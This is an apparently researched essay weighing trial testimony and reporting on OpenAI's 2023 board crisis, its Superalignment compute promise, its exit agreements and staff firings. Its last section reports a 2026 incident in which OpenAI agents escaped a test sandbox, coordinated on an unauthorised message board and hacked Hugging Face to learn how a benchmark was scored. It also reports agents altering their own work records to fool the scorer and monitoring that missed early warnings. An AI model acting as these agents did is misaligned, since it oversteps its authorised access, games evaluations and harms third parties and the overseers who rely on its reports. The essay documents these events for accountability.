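Murati gave her version in a video deposition that jurors watched on 6 May 2026. According to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026), she said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the Deployment Safety Board. Asked if that was true, she answered "No". She had checked with Kwon, and his version and Altman's "were not the same thing". As a precaution, she made sure the safety board reviewed the model.

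The next day, Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, asked his expert witness, the Columbia law professor David Schizer, to assume that Altman had released the model without any safety review. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. But Murati had already testified that the review took place.

Sutskever testified that he had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review or whether Altman had been for or against it. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no.

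McCauley also testified that Altman had misrepresented the legal department's position, but she explained that "we saw screenshots to that effect". Sutskever's screenshots on this subject all came from Murati, so her testimony probably adds little to what Murati said herself.

Murati is the best witness so far because she heard from both Altman and Kwon. Altman probably gave her a wrong account of the legal advice, but he may have misunderstood it. Murati used the milder word "misalignment" for the difference between the two men's accounts, and two people can hear the same lawyer and disagree about what he advised. Kwon's record of what he told Altman would be more useful than anything the directors or Sutskever could add. If Kwon plainly told Altman that the model needed a review, an honest mistake would be hard to believe.

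### The directors' case

Jurors saw Toner's video testimony on 6 and 7 May and McCauley's on 7 May. Toner said that Sutskever's approach to her was a starting point, and that the directors spoke among themselves of "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause". *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes her as saying that the pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. This may be why none of the single-cause explanations circulating in 2023 fitted very well.

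McCauley was more specific, although a lawyer supplied the details. In the extracts printed by Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, she agreed that six incidents had contributed to the decision:

- Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He said the Deployment Safety Board had approved three additions to GPT-4.
- He did not tell the directors that a GPT-4 test had gone ahead in India without the safety board's review.
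- He did not tell them about ChatGPT before its release.
- He claimed that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board.
- He misrepresented the legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo.

She mostly answered "Yes" to each item, so the list doesn't show how much weight the directors gave to any of them. Her answer on India concerns only Altman's silence afterwards, so it doesn't support thezvi's stronger claim that Altman had allowed the test.

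Toner's deposition is more detailed, especially about who would sit on the board. The directors had considered the AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Altman generally proposed people with commercial startup backgrounds, and Toner said he had contributed significantly to the deadlock. He may honestly have thought the company needed business experience. Christiano eventually joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, under Altman.

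In April 2023 Altman emailed the directors that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large. D'Angelo's company, Quora, had a product using language models from OpenAI and its competitors. But according to Toner, the directors had already agreed that a conflict became unacceptable only when a person was closely involved with a company that trained its own advanced models, which Quora did not. Brockman then offered a different reason for removing D'Angelo. Altman promised Toner to talk to D'Angelo about the problem, but she later learned that Altman had complained only about Quora's use of Anthropic's models.

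Toner concluded that the two men were "searching for an excuse". Much of the exchange took place by email, so her account would be easy to check. She also describes an attempt to remove an independent director six months before her paper came out, which makes the paper look less important.

Another of Toner's examples is weaker. Altman wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to the campaign of Will Hurd, a former congressman who he hoped would return to OpenAI's board. Toner saw this as "total disregard for the board's independence". But Altman told the directors about the idea and dropped it after she, McCauley and D'Angelo objected.

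She also said the directors learned that Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund from replies to an email D'Angelo sent the board after people at a dinner asked him how the fund worked. She said she was not surprised to learn of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that Zilis, another director at the time, remembered a stronger reaction and said the whole board had voiced "extreme concern". Zilis has four children with Musk and works for one of his companies, so she is hardly a neutral witness, but she did not rely on Murati to know what the board had been told.

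Cross-examination revealed weaknesses in the directors' case. Toner agreed that they had not let Altman or Brockman give their side, looked at either man's personnel file, or consulted Microsoft, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026).

Sutskever complicated the story about removing Toner by testifying that her paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, that he had discussed her departure with Altman, and that he had supported it "at least at one point". Altman may have won him over by inventing McCauley's opinion, or Sutskever may have already agreed. A false claim that changed a director's mind would be much more serious than one that only reinforced a view he already held.

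McCauley also doubted whether Bret Taylor, who later oversaw the WilmerHale review, could be impartial about Altman. Altman had previously proposed Taylor for the board. As she remembered it, Taylor had told D'Angelo that he had known Altman for a long time, which suggests that he was open about the relationship. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, but felt too far removed from the review to judge its integrity.

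### Altman's answer

Altman testified on 12 May that the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid, and refused to explain. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that he warned them that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos, and they answered that it was too late to stop it. His complaint that they gave him no chance to reply is well supported, since Toner admitted it.

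Molo listed the four witnesses who had said under oath that Altman lied to or misled people: Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley. Altman said he was unaware of their testimony but disagreed with it. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that he did not accept that the board had fired him for lying, and attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, reported that he spoke of "misunderstandings" and called the firing an "incredible betrayal".

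Misunderstanding plausibly explains some of the six incidents, such as the legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo. It does not explain the claim about McCauley well, because she either said that Toner should leave or she didn't. Press reports of his testimony include no specific answer on either point.

He did answer about the Startup Fund, repeating his earlier explanation. He added that he was the only executive without OpenAI equity, so putting anyone else in the position would have caused tax problems. That still doesn't explain why the directors had to learn from a chain of emails who owned the fund.

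### Sutskever's reversal and the talks with Anthropic

Sutskever had not expected OpenAI's employees to "feel strongly either way" about the firing. Within days he signed the letter calling for Altman's return, "because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed". Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* reports that he called this reversal a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt. Wang's page applies the phrase to the firing, but Observer's version fits Sutskever's explanation better.

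Sutskever also described a meeting at which OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company's destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it could be consistent. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but at that moment his answer was "definitely" no. He changed sides because he wanted to save the company, and did not say he had come to trust Altman.

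That same weekend, the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic and putting Dario Amodei in charge. Sutskever remembered both Dario and Daniela Amodei being on a call with the board. Anthropic's side was excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He said that the other directors were "a lot more supportive" and that Toner seemed the most supportive.

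When the transcript became public, Toner wrote on X that "This part is false". According to Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*, she denied making the call happen and disagreed that directors other than Sutskever had supported a merger. In testimony that jurors later saw, she called a merger "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

Sutskever and Toner disagree less about who started the talks than it first appears. Sutskever testified that he didn't know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her, although Marketing AI Institute reports that he identified her as the person who suggested the merger. Toner's denial doesn't rule out an approach by Anthropic, and someone else may have arranged the call.

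Sutskever and Toner disagree about how the other directors felt about a merger. Sutskever hated the idea, so he may have mistaken anyone who wanted to keep listening for a supporter. Toner had a reason to play down her interest, because OpenAI's lawyers were trying to connect her with Anthropic. Eddy asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and its links to Holden Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband. Toner was probably willing to consider a merger but not committed to one. Notes of the call would help settle this, as would an account from D'Angelo, who stayed on the board afterwards and has less reason to defend either of them.

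The directors probably did not plan a handover to Anthropic long in advance. According to Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, Toner said that the executive team was threatening to resign, and the directors turned to more extreme options when Murati was no longer willing to stay as interim chief executive.

### Murati's part

Murati's testimony partly supported both sides. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "Not always" when asked if Altman had been candid and honest with her by autumn 2023. She agreed that he had undermined her and set executives against one another. But she had also wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She called her criticism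 "completely management related".

A document written more than a year before the firing supports Murati on this. On 30 September 2022 she wrote a list of complaints about how the company was run, which she apparently gave to Altman. She told him that "constant panic" was causing chaos, asked him to raise his concerns with her directly, and proposed official channels for changing plans. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes the list at length.

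Other testimony suggests that Murati was more involved in the plan to remove Altman. Sutskever told the jury that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time". He also thought he had probably shown her the finished memo. Toner said that Murati's conversations with the directors had been "a significant factor" in their decision. This is hard to reconcile with Murati's 2024 denial that she had been a major source for the board. She may have complained freely, and even talked about replacing Altman, without expecting the directors to remove him so suddenly.

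Toner harshly criticized Murati's conduct after the firing, calling her "strikingly unsupportive", "remarkably passive" and "totally uninterested" in telling her team about her part in it. Toner thought Murati was watching the wind to decide which side to take, and "didn't realize that she was the wind".

Murati gave a very different account at a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco on 4 June 2026. According to 凤凰网科技's Chinese report, *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), she said she felt she had to act quickly once she realised the decision could be catastrophic, and that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not. She also said she had been clear at every point about what she needed to do, however chaotic it looked from outside.

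Murati's texts show that she was actively involved by Sunday evening. She and Altman exchanged 78 messages in 14 hours. She passed on what the directors were telling her and hoped that Nadella could "help undo this". On Monday she told Microsoft's chief technology officer that they were "close to having the board resign", and her name was first on the employees' letter.

Toner mainly complains that Murati did nothing to help the directors, and the texts support that. They begin two days after the firing, so they can't show whether Murati hesitated on Friday and Saturday. A message from her to the directors on Friday night might show this. If she told them at once that the decision could not stand, her account is right, but if she asked them for time, Toner's is closer.

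Murati testified that the board "wasn't transparent with regard to firing Sam", but one of the texts also qualifies that criticism. Early on Monday she wrote to Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". Hagey may still be right that they gave her no reasons when they first offered her the job. But Murati had heard all their reasons by Sunday night, and she kept working to bring Altman back.

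### Where the main questions stand

In this table, "agreed" means that the main witnesses accept the point or that nobody has seriously disputed it.

| Question | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did Sutskever accuse Altman of lying in a memo before the firing? | Agreed | Sutskever confirmed it under oath. |
| Did most of his screenshots come from Murati? | Agreed | He said that most or all did. |
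| Did the directors hear Altman's side first? | Agreed: no | Toner and Altman both said so. |
| Did the board know about ChatGPT before its launch? | Agreed: no | Altman's defenders dispute only whether it mattered. |
| Did Altman misreport legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo? | Contested | Murati said he did. Altman denied dishonesty in general terms. |
| Did GPT-4 Turbo skip the Deployment Safety Board? | Contested | Molo alleged it, but Murati said she made sure that it did not. |
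| Did Altman invent McCauley's view that Toner should leave? | Contested | McCauley said he misrepresented her. Altman rejected the directors' accusations in general. |
| Did other directors support a merger with Anthropic? | Contested | Sutskever said they did, and Toner disagrees. |
| Did Murati want Altman removed? | Contested | She said no. Sutskever said they had long discussed it. |
| Who first proposed the merger? | Unanswered | Sutskever didn't know, and Toner denies arranging the call. |
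| Did Y Combinator push Altman out for similar behaviour? | Unanswered | Sutskever had the claim from Murati, who had it from Lightcap. |
| Did Altman mean to deceive the board? | Unanswered | He denied it, and the jury did not have to decide. |

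## OpenAI's 2024 safety departures and its exit agreements

Sutskever never went back to work at OpenAI after Altman's return, but he did not formally leave until May 2024. Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with him, resigned the same week. OpenAI then disbanded the team, and a reporter revealed that the company had been threatening to take away the equity of departing employees who refused to promise never to criticise it. OpenAI had also fired another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April.

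The exit agreements matter regardless of the disputes over the other two events, because former employees who had signed one risked losing a lot of money by talking. This limited what outsiders could learn about anything that had happened at OpenAI since 2019.

### Leike's criticism and the reply

When OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023, it planned to build an AI system that could research how to control superhuman AI about as well as a human expert could, and then run that system on a huge scale. Less than a year later, the company told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was closing the team and moving them to other work, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024).

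Leike explained his resignation on X on Friday 17 May. According to Fortune (2024), he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point". He also complained that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had at times struggled to get enough computing power, which made its research increasingly difficult.

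Altman and Brockman thanked him in a joint reply and wrote that OpenAI had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". In Kahn's summary, they wanted to focus on testing models OpenAI was already developing and do less theoretical work on models that did not exist yet. In the passages Kahn quotes, they don't say whether the team had lacked computing power.

Superalignment did empirical research, although the reply makes the disagreement sound like one about method. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI called the task a machine learning problem and said that "we can use today's models to study many of these problems empirically". The team's December 2023 paper described experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. Preparing for future systems was still different from checking the next product, and a company might reasonably put more people on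 the second, but that choice is close to what Leike was complaining about.

No document can show whether OpenAI cared enough about safety. The promise of computing power is easier to check.

### The 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to keeping superintelligent AI under control. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%, and described three ways of reading it. The percentages in this table are shares of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the last column assumes steady use within each year.

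| Reading of the promise | Share per year | Due after ten months |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in each of four years | 20% | About 17% |
| 20% in total, spread evenly | 5% | About 4% |
| 20% in total, mostly in the fourth year | 1–2% for three years, then the rest | About 1–2% |

The words "secured to date" also fixed the amount, so it would be a shrinking share of OpenAI's chips as the company bought more. "Secured" may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would be an innocent reason for a slow start.

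OpenAI also promised the computing power for a research problem, not for a particular team. It called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected "many teams to contribute". Computing power that other groups used for related work could therefore count towards the total, and closing the team did not by itself break the promise.

Few people remembered these qualifications. Even Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). He was about to run the team, so his remark suggests he expected a lot of computing power fairly soon. OpenAI's leaders are unlikely to have wanted job applicants to read the announcement as a promise of 1% a year until 2026.

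### What the team received

Kahn spoke to six people who knew the team's work, and all of them said it never got close to 20% of the July 2023 total. OpenAI reviewed each team's allocation every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between reviews. The sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Murati was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

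The agreement of six sources is good evidence that the team was short of computing power, especially as Leike had said so under his own name, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. If the promise meant 5% a year, the team was due only about 4% by May 2024, not the full 20%. Kahn's sources gave him no figure for the share it had received. They may also not have known how much computing power other teams were using on the same problem.

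The refusals are stronger evidence against OpenAI than the missing 20%. A company that planned to make most of its contribution in the fourth year might also have kept the early budget small. But it would have had less reason to keep refusing extra requests from the team it had called its main bet, and little reason to close that team in the first year. OpenAI probably did not keep the promise as most readers understood it, although it could argue that the four years do not end until July 2027.

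Five sources said the team's shortage of computing power got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, while one said the team had been short from the start. Both accounts could be true. If the shortage did get worse, Altman's side may have been punishing the team because its co-leader, Sutskever, had voted against him. But the sources also gave a simpler explanation. They said Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to argue for the team's share, and that he had no access to its work after November 2023, despite reports that he was still leading it remotely.

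The 2026 trial added little on this point. According to Piedmont Exedra, former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell testified that she learned at the end of 2024 that the company was dissolving its AGI Readiness Team and would also disband Superalignment. Kahn wrote his article within days of Superalignment's closure, so his date of May 2024 is much more reliable, and Campbell or the reporter probably merged two events. Campbell accepted on cross-examination that OpenAI also needed computing power to develop its commercial products. That is a plausible reason for refusing Superalignment's requests, but it doesn't show how much computing power the team got.

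### How the exit agreements worked

Kahn's sources refused to be named because they feared losing their jobs, their equity or both, and their fear about equity was well founded.

OpenAI paid its staff largely in equity, which vested over time. Employees usually think of vested equity as theirs, like salary they have already received. But people who left OpenAI got a letter saying "you are required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" if they wanted to keep it. The exit papers also barred them for life from criticising OpenAI or revealing that they had agreed to this, and OpenAI offered them only the equity they had already earned in return.

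Almost every departing employee signed the exit agreement, but Daniel Kokotajlo, whose job had included forecasting the future of AI, refused when he resigned in 2024. Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the terms on 17 May, the day of Leike's posts. Five days later she published a second article based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents.

Piper's documents show how OpenAI pressured people who hesitated to sign. In two cases the papers expired after seven days, not 60. When one employee asked for another two weeks, a company representative answered that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

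One former employee refused the first agreement and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped saying it might cancel his equity and instead told him he would not be allowed to sell it. Shares in a private company have no open market, so OpenAI's staff depended on occasional tender offers, which are sales organised by the company. Someone excluded from every tender offer would still own the shares but might wait years to get any money for them.

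### What Altman knew

Altman apologised on X on 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that its exit documents should not have included the threat. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

Piper accepted that the first claim was technically true, though the threat about tender offers made it less reassuring. Her second article challenged Altman's claim about what he knew. She had found the documents that set up the holding company for employees' equity, with Altman's signature in three places and the date 10 April 2023. They gave OpenAI the power to cancel the equity of anyone who did not sign a release within 60 days, to reduce a dismissed employee's holding to nothing "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company", and to choose who took part in tender offers.

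Gizmodo wrote that the documents "suggest Altman did know". They show that he had the chance to know and was responsible for knowing. But a chief executive signs many long documents drafted by lawyers, and his signature would be there whether or not he had studied these passages. The signature is therefore weaker evidence that he knew than it seems, although a lawyer should have pointed out such an unusual rule to him.

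The documents are harder to reconcile with the account of Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer. He told staff that the provision had existed since 2019 and that "the team did catch this ~month ago". Yet his name was on the letter that told people to sign or lose their equity. That threat was the point of the letter, so he could hardly have missed it if he had read it. By his account, people at OpenAI had also known about the problem for about a month before Piper wrote about it, but the company released former employees from the agreements only after her articles.

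The switch from threatening to cancel equity to threatening to block its sale may be the best place to look for evidence of what Altman knew, because somebody had to approve a new threat against a former employee who had hired a lawyer. Piper could not find out who approved it, and OpenAI did not answer directly when she asked how the clauses had got into documents that Altman signed.

In April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that Altman "had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the exit agreements and how involved he had been. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, reported that Markov made the accusation in a three-page declaration supporting the group's brief. According to Futurism, Altman had denied all knowledge of the clause at a staff meeting shortly before Piper published the documents.

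Markov's declaration is good evidence that Altman repeated his denial to employees. It adds much less on whether the denial was false, since Markov seems to have based that conclusion on documents Piper had already published. He worked at Anthropic by then, which gave him a reason to think badly of OpenAI, but he told Goldman that much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose money if Musk won. The judge declined to accept the group's brief because it made factual claims and did not help her with the legal questions she had to decide at that stage.

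### The accounts that nobody could give

After Piper's second article, OpenAI changed its position again and said it would remove the nondisparagement clause from its standard exit papers and release former employees from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". This was a much bigger concession than Altman's apology, which had left it to worried former employees to contact him.

The exception for mutual non-disparagement agreements probably affected few people, but they may have been important ones. Senior people were the most likely to have lawyers who could get OpenAI to promise not to criticise them in return. Anyone with such an agreement was still bound by it after May 2024.

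The clause makes the earlier record harder to interpret. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, when the clause was already in use, and for years they said almost nothing critical about the company. They may have chosen not to criticize it, or they may have signed an agreement not to. The terms their lawyers negotiated are not public. Dario Amodei's bluntest remarks date from after OpenAI released former employees from the clause in May 2024, which fits the idea that a contract had kept him quiet, though the companies' rivalry could also explain the timing.

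The exit agreements probably had a larger effect on the crisis of November 2023. When the directors would not explain why they had fired Altman, former employees were the obvious people to ask, because they had worked with him and no longer depended on him for a job. But most of them could not have described a bad experience, or even explained why they were refusing to comment, without endangering their equity. People who admired him were free to talk, so the public heard a lot from his supporters, while his critics mostly spoke anonymously.

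The clause does not explain everything about that week, because it bound only people who had left. It did not bind the hundreds of current employees who signed the letter demanding Altman's return, or the directors, who had other reasons for saying so little. Still, before May 2024, former employees who thought OpenAI dishonest were nearly as likely to stay silent as those who were happy with it, so their silence should not have counted in the company's favour. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper as saying that there were so many theories about that month's resignations because "no one who had once worked at OpenAI was talking".

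Some people doubted that OpenAI had released everyone from their non-disparagement agreements. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* argued that the company had silenced hundreds of former employees, and noted how few had publicly confirmed their release. It proposed that people publish a statement saying they were not bound, which they could take down if that changed. But most people who get a release letter have no reason to announce it, so the small number of confirmations was weak evidence that many were still bound.

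Former employees have said more since then. Some signed the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024, and twelve, most of whom had worked on AI safety or policy, signed the 2025 court brief. Kokotajlo's explanation for resigning has stayed much the same. In 2024 he told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". In September 2026 he told a Senate subcommittee that he had resigned partly because he no longer expected OpenAI to act responsibly, and partly "so I could speak more freely" (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

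### The firing of Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024 Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Their source was one unnamed person, and it was not clear what either man was accused of leaking. The reporters described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever. Izmailov worked on reasoning but had spent time on the safety team.

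Aschenbrenner gave his side in June, on the Dwarkesh Podcast. It involves two documents, which are easy to confuse.

He sent the first, a memo criticising OpenAI's security, to the board. He said the human resources department then gave him a formal warning. He also said OpenAI's leaders were very unhappy that he had involved the board, and that the board had apparently pressed them about it.

The second was what he called a brainstorming document about the preparedness, safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. He said he had written it in 2023 and shown it to three outside researchers for feedback, which he described as "the leak" in the extracts printed by NDTV.

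The two sides seem to agree that Aschenbrenner shared a document with outsiders. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, OpenAI said the document was sensitive, which Aschenbrenner denies. Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's case comes from Aschenbrenner, who had an obvious interest in making the document sound harmless. But he described its subject and said how many people had seen it, which was more than Woo and Palazzolo's source had offered.

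Aschenbrenner does not claim that OpenAI made up the leak entirely, but he says the company told him that the memo was also "a major reason" for firing him. He has firsthand knowledge of what he was told, and if he is right, OpenAI's public explanation was true but left out a major reason. A dismissal letter or a note of the meeting could confirm his account. Without one, the available evidence is his word and OpenAI's charge, which the company has not supported by describing what was in the document.

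He also said that OpenAI questioned him about his team's "loyalty to the company". This points to a third possible motive for firing him, since he was close to Sutskever and OpenAI fired him soon after Altman regained his seat on the board. Investigators do not need to ask about loyalty in an ordinary leak inquiry, though they might ask anyway if they suspected someone of passing on secrets.

Izmailov's case could help show whether the memo mattered. If he shared similar material and never complained to the board, OpenAI may well have fired Aschenbrenner for the leak alone. But what Izmailov allegedly leaked is still not public. OpenAI gave a similar reason when it fired three more safety researchers in October 2026.

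Fortune (2025) reported that Aschenbrenner published a long, widely shared essay on the future of AI two months after losing his job, and later built a hedge fund on its ideas. Being known as the man OpenAI fired for warning about its security helps him as the manager of such a fund. But he told this story in June 2024, when he was just becoming well known, and he included the part about sharing a document, which hurts his case.

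## The 2026 Hugging Face incident and the firing of three safety researchers

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack software. Without being told to, hundreds of them escaped the isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

Outsiders know more about this break-in than about any of the earlier crises, because OpenAI had records of the agents' messages to each other and their step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders know far less about why OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers less than three months later.

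### Five accounts in six weeks

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent had compromised its systems. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) announced this the next day, in a statement updated on 28 and 29 July. Hugging Face published a post-mortem in late July. OpenAI had contributed to it, so the two companies' July accounts are not independent.

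Two longer accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI released a technical report and summarised it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Cotra was one of the researchers OpenAI's old board had considered as a possible director.

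The test was a benchmark called ExploitGym. It gives each agent a program with a particular flaw, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters.

| Date | Who gave the account | How many agents attacked | What they wanted from Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | No figure | Solutions to the test |
| Late July | Hugging Face | One, in press coverage | Answers that would pass the test |
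| 26 August | OpenAI | No figure | Solutions, but also a way to satisfy the test's scoring |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood researchers | About 700 | Mainly clues to how the test was scored |

### From one or two agents to about 700

Before the August reports, people generally believed that one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The figure grew partly because the early accounts referred to models rather than agents. OpenAI's first statement mentioned two models, which can easily run as hundreds of agents because each running copy of a model is a separate agent.

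About 1,200 agents found a message board they were not supposed to have, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI gave no number in its own report but said METR's was accurate.

The estimate looks sound. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages from the message board at random and searched their records for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their records were responsible for well over 95% of the activity. The Examiner also wrote that the attack lasted six days, which is less accurate. The agents used the board from 8 to 13 July, but most of the attack took place on 11 and 12 July.

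OpenAI changed its description of the models too. On 21 July it named GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it explained that the second model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this prototype accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. The word "pre-release" had therefore wrongly suggested that customers would soon be using the model that did most of the damage. OpenAI dated this change, and Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes are a failure of public reporting only when a company makes them silently.

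### What the agents were after

In July, both companies thought the agents had been looking for answers. OpenAI wrote that the agents were "hyperfocused on finding a solution". Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked more than to steal answers.

Their evidence is strong. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. They attacked Hugging Face more than two days later, which would have been pointless if they had wanted only the answers. Some agents had read the paper that describes the test and concluded that a second check would look at how they got the answer. They hoped that records of other test runs, stored at Hugging Face, would show how that check worked.

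The theft of test data fits either motive, because such data might contain both answers and clues about the scoring. But the order of events fits only the scoring explanation well.

OpenAI's August account includes both motives. It calls the agents' search for solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, but later explains that most of the agents already had the correct answer and kept attacking because they thought it was not enough. So the two August accounts differ mainly in emphasis, while the July accounts missed the main motive. OpenAI also revealed that its own version of the test never made the second check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

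Both August accounts attribute much of the agents' persistence to impossible tasks. The test's builders estimate that 30 to 40% of its programs can't be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

### Whether the agents knew they were breaking the rules

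Fortune (2026) wrote on 29 July, after Hugging Face's post-mortem, that "the AI didn't know it was hacking". It quoted Adrien Carreira, who had helped write the post-mortem, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The agents' reasoning, which outsiders saw in August, contradicts Fortune. One agent wrote of the attack, "This is arguably unauthorized." Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they expected it to help the group. This does not necessarily contradict Carreira, because an agent could know all that and still try not to cause damage.

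OpenAI published messages from several agents that refused to take part in the attack or objected to particular tactics. But of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly joined it.

At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own work, and about 7% managed it in small experiments. In every case the researchers saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not the people at OpenAI. Altering records is worrying either way, but news reports that the agents tried to "cover their tracks" made it sound as though they were hiding the attack from investigators.

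### What OpenAI had missed

OpenAI's first statement credited its security team with discovering the unusual activity internally. The statement was true but left out a lot, as OpenAI admitted in August. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. The alert that finally led to an investigation came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the incident.

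Rep. Casar's office had already pointed out in a congressional oversight letter that the break-in seemed to have happened several days before OpenAI knew about it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summed up the August report as an account of warnings the company had missed or not acted on. Companies rarely invent such failures, so OpenAI's admission is good evidence.

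OpenAI's claim about monitoring is weaker. The company says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But it had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for exactly this behaviour. The outside investigators did not check the claim, because the terms of their investigation excluded the company's safeguards.

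OpenAI also wrote on 28 July that it had found no other activity as severe or as large. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that around the end of September the company told more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its agents. Both statements could be true, since most of the cases may have been minor, but few readers of the July update would have expected so many.

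### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI agreed terms with METR and Redwood on 29 July. It planned for the three investigators to spend two days at its offices, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, and they estimate they used about $400,000 worth.

OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. This left out the message boards that agents used in May, during training, and most of the week before 19 July, when agents gained much deeper access to OpenAI's own systems.

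The investigators could answer seven questions:

- Which models took part, and had OpenAI meant to release them?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
- Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
- Did they work together?
- Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

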